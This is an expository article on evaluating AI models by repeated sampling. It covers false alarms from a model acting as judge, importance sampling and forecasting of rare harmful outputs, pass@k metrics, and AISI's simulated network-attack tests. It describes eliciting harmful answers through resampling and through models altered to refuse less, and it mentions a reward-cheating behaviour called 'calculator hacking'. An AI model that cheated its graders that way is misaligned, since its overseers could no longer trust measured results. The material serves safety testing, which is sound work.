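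A judge that is almost always right can still produce a large number of false alarms here, because one flagged answer in 10,000 is enough to mark a request as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, the chance that it flags at least one of 10,000 safe answers is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on 63% of requests, which is almost exactly Qwen's score. Testing one greedy answer per request would produce almost no false alarms, so judge errors alone could create a large gap between the two columns.

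The paper's section on limitations acknowledges that such judges make mistakes, but it reports no false positive rate and no human check of the flagged answers. The results themselves give some reassurance, however. The same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even if every one of those flags was wrong, a uniform error rate could be no higher than about 2 in 100,000, since

1 − (1 − 0.00002)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 18%

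We can use this worst case to correct the other scores. If false alarms alone would mark 17.9% of requests, the true share for Llama-3.1-8B is 1 − 0.260/0.821, or about 68% instead of 74%. For Qwen, it is about 56% instead of 64%. For Phi-4, it falls from 27% to 11%, so judge error could account for more than half of its score.

This correction assumes that the judge mislabels every model's safe answers as harmful at the same rate, which may be untrue. The judge may mislabel a refusal more often when the model discusses the topic before declining than when it refuses in one short sentence. The judge may also miss harmful answers, which would make the true figures higher.

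A fairly small human check would have settled most of this. A request counts once one harmful answer to it is confirmed, so a reviewer could read one flagged answer per request and read another only if the first turned out to be harmless. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reviewer would start with about 232 of the 3.13 million answers.

### Studies with fewer repeats

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) repeated each prompt up to 100 times. The first stage tested one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B, and about 5.5% of its answers were failures at a temperature of 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 removed only slightly more than a quarter of the failures.

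Broadwater also counted incoherent answers and some failures to refuse, so these are not rates of dangerous output. Broadwater does not report how many prompts this stage used. If there were few, the results could depend heavily on which prompts were used, even if the model answered each one many times.

Broadwater concludes that tests with few samples systematically underestimate the failure rate, and shows an estimate that starts near zero and rises as samples accumulate. But if the answers are independent, as the study assumes, the share of prompts with at least one failure has to grow with more samples, while the estimated failure rate does not. A rise in that estimate is probably due to chance in the early samples or a different way of counting.

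The second stage gives a better idea of what one answer misses. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered about 225 safety prompts three times each at a temperature of 0. On average, 14.4% of the answers failed, and 18.3% of the prompt-model pairs failed at least once in three answers. A single answer would therefore have exposed about four fifths of the pairs that three answers did. Most of these failures recurred almost every time, unlike the rare ones that took Angell and colleagues thousands of attempts to find.

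Broadwater reports that with more samples, the failure rates of some models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two, and the models' ranking changed. The paper gives few of the numbers behind this claim.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that greedy tests create an illusion of safety that grows as models become more capable. They report that the share of harmful prompts that succeed against LLaMA-3.1-8B rises from 6% with greedy decoding to 32% with eight sampled answers. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, it rises from 3% to 28%.

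The paper's basic arithmetic is sound and is the same as for pass@k, but these numbers may come from simulations rather than measurements. Their table's caption includes the phrase "In our simulations", and the caption of a similar table on reasoning refers to "simulated values". The paper does not clearly state how many prompts it used or which judge decided what was harmful. It also reports that many models reach success rates of 10% to 30% with 16 or 32 samples, although the table gives 28% to 75% with only eight, and taking more samples cannot lower the chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

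Even if we accept the table, it only weakly supports the claim about capability. Joshi and colleagues measure the illusion as the share of the eight-sample risk that greedy decoding misses, which rises from 45% for Mistral-7B to 89% for the DeepSeek model. But across the five models in that range, the gap between the two tests stays between 25 and 27 percentage points. The share rises because the greedy rate falls from 30% to 3%, so a nearly constant gap makes up more of the total.

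### Measuring a rare rate with fewer answers

Estimating a rate of one in 10,000 by counting takes tens of thousands of answers. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered model gives it once in ten. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. The altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give this answer, so each occurrence counts as only 1/1,000. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50 × (1/1,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

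In general, for k answers x₁ to xₖ from the altered model, the estimate is

(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, P is the probability that the original model gives that exact answer, and Q is the probability that the altered model does. A tester can calculate both by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

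Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the idea to rare inputs instead of rare answers. Using very small models with greedy decoding, they estimated how often random text would make a model output a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Importance sampling did better than the other methods they tried, with about 65,000 model runs per estimate.

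Angell and colleagues applied this method to harmful answers. They changed the original model's internal activity so that it refused less often, then blended this altered model with the original to keep the answers from becoming too different. With the blended model, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and making up facts, and it helped most when the fault was rare.

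The saving is far below the factor of 1,000 in the example because real models can give a harmful answer in many ways, and the altered model does not make them all more likely to the same degree. Suppose the original model has a second harmful answer, also with a probability of one in 10,000, but the altered model gives it only one time in 5,000. The true rate is now two in 10,000. About 90% of batches of 500 will miss the second answer and give an estimate of about half the true rate. When the second answer does appear, its large weight makes the estimate more than five times too high. These errors cancel out only when averaged over many batches, which does not help a tester who has just one.

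Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including safe ones flagged by mistake, so it doesn't correct the judge's errors either.

Another weakness of the comparison with ordinary sampling is that Angell and colleagues left out requests for which none of 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. An overestimate would be hardest to notice on these requests. For one request to Phi-4, the method put the probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion. Checking that estimate by counting would take about 200 billion answers to expect a single harmful one, so estimates this small depend entirely on the method.

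Reichherzer and colleagues tested estimates of rare failure rates against direct counts from many more attempts. In their main example, a model has to write a program that compares two secret codes without its running time revealing anything about them. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand attempts typically contained no failure, so they also used an altered model, which failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. They used the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with the strength of the alteration, then extended the trend back to the original model.

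Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 using roughly 1,000 checked attempts and a scan that needed no checking. Direct counting can need hundreds of thousands of checked attempts. In the example, a program identified the failures by fixed rules, which avoids most of the uncertainty of using a model as the judge.

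In a comparison on the same kind of data, importance sampling was more accurate than the trend line for short pieces of code, where the failure takes only one form. For longer functions, which can fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off because the altered model did not reproduce every kind of failure.

### Forecasting harm at a larger scale

A developer also has to judge how a model will respond to queries that nobody has tested. To do this, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test query's chance p of producing the harmful output, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the highest value in a much larger set of queries. The method assumes that −log p for the worst query shrinks as a power of the number of queries.

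For example, suppose −log p (with natural logarithms) is 8 for the worst query in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000. It halved when the number of queries grew tenfold, so the forecast is 2 for the worst in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000. The four values correspond to probabilities of about 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37%.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the output |
|---|---|
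| 100 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 14% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 37% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

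Some forecasts were far off. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a tester can calculate that without sampling. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so that probability understates the risk. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But that experiment counted any answer containing a certain keyword, which could include answers that gave no help.

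Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentence with their own estimates of the chance of harm. They split their 7,725 paraphrases at random and used 30% to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. This was an easy test because almost every request had paraphrases in both groups, so the queries in the 70% were mostly new wordings of requests already used to make the predictions.

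Forecasts of this kind can fail completely if a rare type of query is missing from the test. If a share ε of queries belongs to that type, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that m test queries include none of them and N queries in deployment include at least one:

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

If one type of query makes up one in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 queries contains none of that type and a deployment of a million contains at least one. A curve fitted to the other queries would not reveal this risk, even if the missing type almost always produces harmful answers.

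Testers can at least estimate how likely a new kind of failure is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) takes the species-counting approach used for software faults and applies it to testing AI systems before release. It also extends the approach to cases where the test tasks differ from users' tasks.

Forecasts for a real release have to account for such differences. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested such forecasts. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automatic grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, it applied the same grader to real traffic. One answer per conversation is enough to estimate the average rate, which is the aim here.

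Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. Much of that accuracy is because rates change slowly. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. It did better where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, coming closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 such categories.

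Using the same grader throughout makes the two sets of rates comparable, but both will include any responses it wrongly flags. A close match therefore shows that the forecast predicted the rate the grader measured, which may differ from the true rate of misbehaviour.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

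## How many attempts should a capability test allow?

Standards differ on whether a model that completes a task once in 100 attempts has the capability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, treat a problem as within a model's scope if any of its sampled solutions is correct. The GDELT Project's *AGI & LLM Reasoning* is stricter. It recommends three to five runs and accepts a result as a capability only if most of them succeed. On benchmarks, it would mark a question as failed if the model gets it wrong even once in five runs.

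The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, gives the example of a model describing a picture from a Russian news broadcast. The model's first answer connected the words "Bolshaya igra" to a supposed Russian theory about a long struggle with the West. Its third answer correctly identified them as the name of the talk show in the picture. The first answer was impressive but wrong, so the example is a better argument for checking answers than for requiring most runs to succeed.

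Counting a single success makes sense when failures are cheap and someone can recognise the success. An attacker may not have that luxury, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of ending the attack for good. The attacker's chance of eventual success is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose each try has a 30% chance of success (p), and the attacker keeps trying until one succeeds or a failure ends the attack. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 100% if failures have no consequences, 81% if one failure in ten ends the attack, 46% if half of failures do, and 30% if the first failure always does.

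### How to rule out guesses

A rare success may be a guess, or it may come from a sound method that the model seldom finds. Only a guess is a reason to doubt the capability. The table shows how often a series of random guesses includes the right answer.

| Possible answers | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 29% | 97% | almost 100% |
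| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

*Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A small Qwen model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but random guessing would almost certainly have done the same.

A rule that requires most runs to succeed can accept guesses and reject real ability. On a question with four options, random guesses are right in at least three of five runs about 10% of the time. Now suppose a model gives the right answer in 10 of 1,024 attempts at a question with 1,000 possible answers. Random guessing would produce about one right answer on average, and would produce ten or more in fewer than one in a million such tests. The model is clearly not guessing at random, but it fails the rule because far fewer than half of its attempts succeed.

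Comparing the success rate with a guessing baseline is therefore more informative. But the baseline can be too low, because models guess plausible answers more often than implausible ones. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts, and for five of the six problems they could judge from a harder contest. Lucky guesses were therefore probably rare but not absent.

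In a capture-the-flag task, an agent has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which is practically impossible to guess. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) included 71 of these tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). To exclude lucky successes, they counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts. That rule is sensible for short answers, but one retrieved flag is already good evidence, and the rule misses many tasks that a model can sometimes do. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time, but at least twice only 26% of the time.

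### Three scores from the same attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, which for a single task is pᵏ. The table compares them for the three benchmarks used earlier, which all have an average success rate of 50%.

| Success rates of the tasks | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 0.5 | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
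| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Half at 1, half at 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A tester can calculate all three scores from the same recorded attempts. With c successes in n attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). For seven successes in ten attempts, this gives a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29%. Simply cubing 0.7 gives 34%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

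*Beyond Pass@k* proposes stating the required reliability directly. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of attempts. Averaging Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives pass@1. Pass@k is also an average of Cover@τ, but with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹, which are larger at low thresholds. For pass@100, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 3%. The same derivation for pass^k gives weights of kτᵏ⁻¹, so 95% of the weight in pass^100 falls on thresholds above 97%.

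### Does training add abilities or only raise p?

A dispute about reinforcement learning depends largely on which of these scores counts. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for each correct one. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes correct solutions more likely but adds no new ones, and that it can reduce the number of problems a model is able to solve.

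Allowing more attempts can reverse which model scores higher. Suppose the base model solves every task 10% of the time, while the trained model solves 60% of the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the others. With one attempt, the trained model leads by 48% to 10%. With nine, the base model solves 61.3% and the trained model 60.0%. As attempts increase further, the base model's score approaches 100%, while the trained model's can never exceed 60%.

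*Beyond Pass@k* objects that guessing may explain the base models' late gains in mathematics, and that pass@k ignores reliability. Its experiments used problems that differed from the training problems. In one group of five tasks, the base model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of attempts, while the best training method raised this to 33.6%. At a threshold of four fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 23.3%. The ranking of training methods also changed with the threshold. On a set of calculus problems, the method with the highest pass@1 ranked third at the four-fifths threshold.

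Guessing cannot fully explain the reversal, because Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. But the reversal does not always appear. *INFUSER* (2026) reports that its trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to 128 attempts on four mathematics benchmarks. On a test of general reasoning, the base model overtook it at four attempts.

Both sides can be right because they define "ability" differently. Raising the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 0.1% to 50% matters little to someone who can make and check 10,000 attempts, but a great deal to someone who has to use the first answer.

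### When every attempt has to succeed

An agent that works without supervision needs to succeed consistently. One that completes each task 90% of the time gets through ten tasks without a failure only 35% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that such an agent may still be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if nobody does.

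The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero, except for reasoning models that did not let users set it. For each task, they calculated a consistency score of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

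Consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often solved it on some attempts and failed on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. A broader reliability score, which also covered reworded instructions, faulty tools and the agents' confidence in their own work, improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose.

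The consistency scores are probably too high. A task with p = 0.5 is as inconsistent as possible and should score 0, but with only five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because a few runs often agree more by chance than many runs would.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

A single attempt could have missed Claude Mythos Preview's ability to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish the attack and did so in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

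AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

| Model and simulation | Finished | Missed by 1 attempt | Missed by 3 attempts | Missed by 5 attempts |
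|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 70% | 29% | 8% |
| Newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| Newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 70% | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 70% | 29% | 8% |

The last three columns give the chance that a random selection from the ten recorded attempts would have contained no success. If AISI had made one attempt at each simulation, it would have had only an 18% chance of seeing the newer version finish both, and a 28% chance of seeing it finish neither.

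Ten attempts still give only a rough estimate of p. By the 5% convention, three successes in ten are compatible with any p from about 7% to 65%, so the chance that a single attempt misses the result could be from 35% to 93%. The rise from three to six successes is weak evidence that the newer version is better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine times in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get at least six of those successes 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, since the first version could not finish that simulation.

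Testers miss less in a single attempt if they record partial progress. The first version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test. A tester who saw one failed attempt reach step 22 would at least know that the model could get far into the attack.

AISI makes fewer attempts on tests with more tasks. In its capture-the-flag tests, recent models attempted each task five times. That works well for estimating an average over many tasks, but five failures on one task are still compatible with a success rate of up to 45% per attempt.

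Failed attempts also have less serious consequences in the simulations than they would for a real attacker, because there are no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The success rates therefore apply to small, poorly defended networks where the attacker already has access.

### Longer attempts or more attempts?

An agent's success rate depends on its token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write before the test stops it. If the budget is too small for any solution, more attempts won't help. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who allowed only 10 million would probably have seen no success even in a thousand attempts.

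Harder tasks tend to need larger token budgets. Across tests of software engineering and cybersecurity, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest cybersecurity tasks leading models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

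A tester with a fixed total number of tokens can use them for one long attempt or several short ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is also enough for 25 of the shorter attempts. If each short attempt has a 5% chance of solving any given task, 25 attempts would solve about 72% of the tasks, far more than the single long attempt. But if the model always solves the same 5% of tasks within 2 million tokens and never solves the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%.

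McFadyen and colleagues measured the difference with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They compared one attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the average results at the largest total budget tested (between 5 and 30 million tokens). The last column shows the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

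| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

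In the first two benchmarks, the model answers without tools, so even a tenth of the budget is usually enough. In the other three, the agent works through many steps, and ten attempts do better only when each has enough tokens to make progress.

The gains on the first two benchmarks partly depend on the rule for ending an attempt. A model could revise its answer during an attempt, but the software stopped the attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row. When the models were not told whether their answers were right, this rule ended 98% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and all of them on HealthBench. Most single attempts therefore ended before using all their tokens, while ten separate attempts could use more of the total token budget.

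Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. That comparison used only 12 problems, but the gain from splitting also tended to be smaller for newer models on the other four benchmarks.

A sensible order is to increase the budget per attempt until the success rate stops rising, then use what is left for repeats. On hard tasks, the rate may still be rising when the available budget runs out. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers the same two attack simulations, found no plateau. When the success rate is still rising, a measured failure rate holds only for budgets up to the one tested.

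### What official guidance recommends

NIST and an international group of government bodies have both published advice on such choices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, and NIST invited comments until 31 March. The international group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its *Best Practice* in July 2026. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, back this guidance, which still cites the NIST draft rather than a final version.

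The two differ somewhat on repeated attempts. The network tells evaluators to run several trials per item, weigh the number against their budget and record it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the NIST draft lists the number of trials as a setting and presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Drawing on the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the comment argues that NIST should make repeated runs a basic requirement, because a single run cannot show whether a model always fails the same tasks.

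The network does not recommend a temperature, but it asks evaluators to record and justify their choice and warns that answers can vary even at zero. It also points out that pass@k, a majority vote and the average over trials measure different things. It suggests using an average for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. The Princeton comment notes that the NIST draft similarly allows high-stakes assessments to focus on the best or worst case.

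The network also advises evaluators to tune prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. This matters more when a test allows many attempts, because a tester who tries 20 prompts on the final tasks and reports the best result has in effect made extra attempts without counting them.

The network's document does not specify how many trials are enough. It also does not cover tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. In those tests, the token budget can matter as much as the number of attempts, and AISI notes that only some organisations report such limits.

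### A recent benchmark with one attempt per task

Some researchers still allow only one attempt per task because of cost. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 430 software vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the models had to analyse the code, demonstrate the fault and write a working attack. Each model attempted each of these 1,290 tasks once, with up to five million tokens.

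Saebo and colleagues explain that they lacked the resources to repeat runs, and that a single random answer has little influence on their main results because these combine so many tasks. A full second round for all ten models could take up to 64.5 billion tokens, although many requests would end early in a refusal.

Their argument holds for the averages. Three models with downloadable weights completed 59% to 64% of the riskier requests that the researchers could check automatically, and a second run would probably give similar figures. Smaller comparisons are less reliable. In a side experiment, giving one model a demonstration of the fault raised its successful attacks from 15 to 26 of 27 in one group of tasks, a gain too large to be easily explained by chance. In another group, they rose from 14 to 17 of 24, which could easily be chance.

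Five models refused all 860 requests for demonstrations and attacks. By the 3/n rule, they probably comply with less than 0.35% of such requests on average, though a particular request might still succeed if repeated. The providers' filters produced nearly all the refusals by models without downloadable weights. Such filters may be more consistent than a model's sampled answers, but the study did not test this.

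The researchers could have estimated the variation more cheaply by repeating a random quarter of the requests, as Cheng and colleagues did with coding tasks. That would have increased the cost by about a quarter.

### Planning a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can carry out a certain network attack. The number of attempts in the test should depend on how many a real attacker could make. If an attacker could make 20 attempts without being caught, and an even chance of at least one success would be a serious concern, then the lowest concerning success rate per attempt, p, satisfies 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.5, which gives p of about 3.4%.

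To exclude a p that high by the 5% convention, the evaluator needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.034) attempts, or 87, and all of them must fail. However many attempts the attacker would make, the evaluator needs about 4.3 times as many, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.5 is 4.3.

AISI's capture-the-flag attempts cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and none cost more than $60. The table uses these figures.

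| Attempts the attacker could make | Smallest p of concern | Failures needed to exclude it | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $60 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | $50 | $300 |
| 20 | 3.4% | 87 | $870 | $5,220 |
| 100 | 0.69% | 433 | $4,330 | $25,980 |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 4,322 | $43,220 | $259,320 |

The higher price may be more realistic when every attempt in a test fails, since failed attempts often run until the budget is spent. By this standard, ten failures would rule out an even chance of success only for an attacker limited to two attempts.

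The test could then go as follows:

1. Decide what counts as success and how to check it. The chance of passing by a guess or by a fault in the checker should be far below 3.4%.
2. Tune the prompts and tools on other tasks, and try larger token budgets until progress levels off or the budget matches what the attacker could spend.
3. Fix the model version, the settings and the maximum of 87 attempts, and start every attempt in a fresh copy of the environment.
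4. Stop at the first confirmed success if the only question is whether the model can do the task. If the success rate matters too, complete all 87.
5. If every attempt fails, report that p is probably below 3.4% with this set-up and budget.

Stopping at the first success makes the test much cheaper when the model is capable. At p = 30%, the first success takes 3.3 attempts on average, which cost about $33.

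If the evaluator tests 20 different attacks, 87 attempts at each are too few. A model with p = 3.4% on every attack would have a 64% chance of failing all 87 attempts on at least one, and the evaluator would wrongly clear that attack. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%, the evaluator can limit the chance to 0.25% (0.05/20) for each attack. This takes 173 attempts per attack and, at $10 per attempt, raises the cost of the whole test to $34,600.
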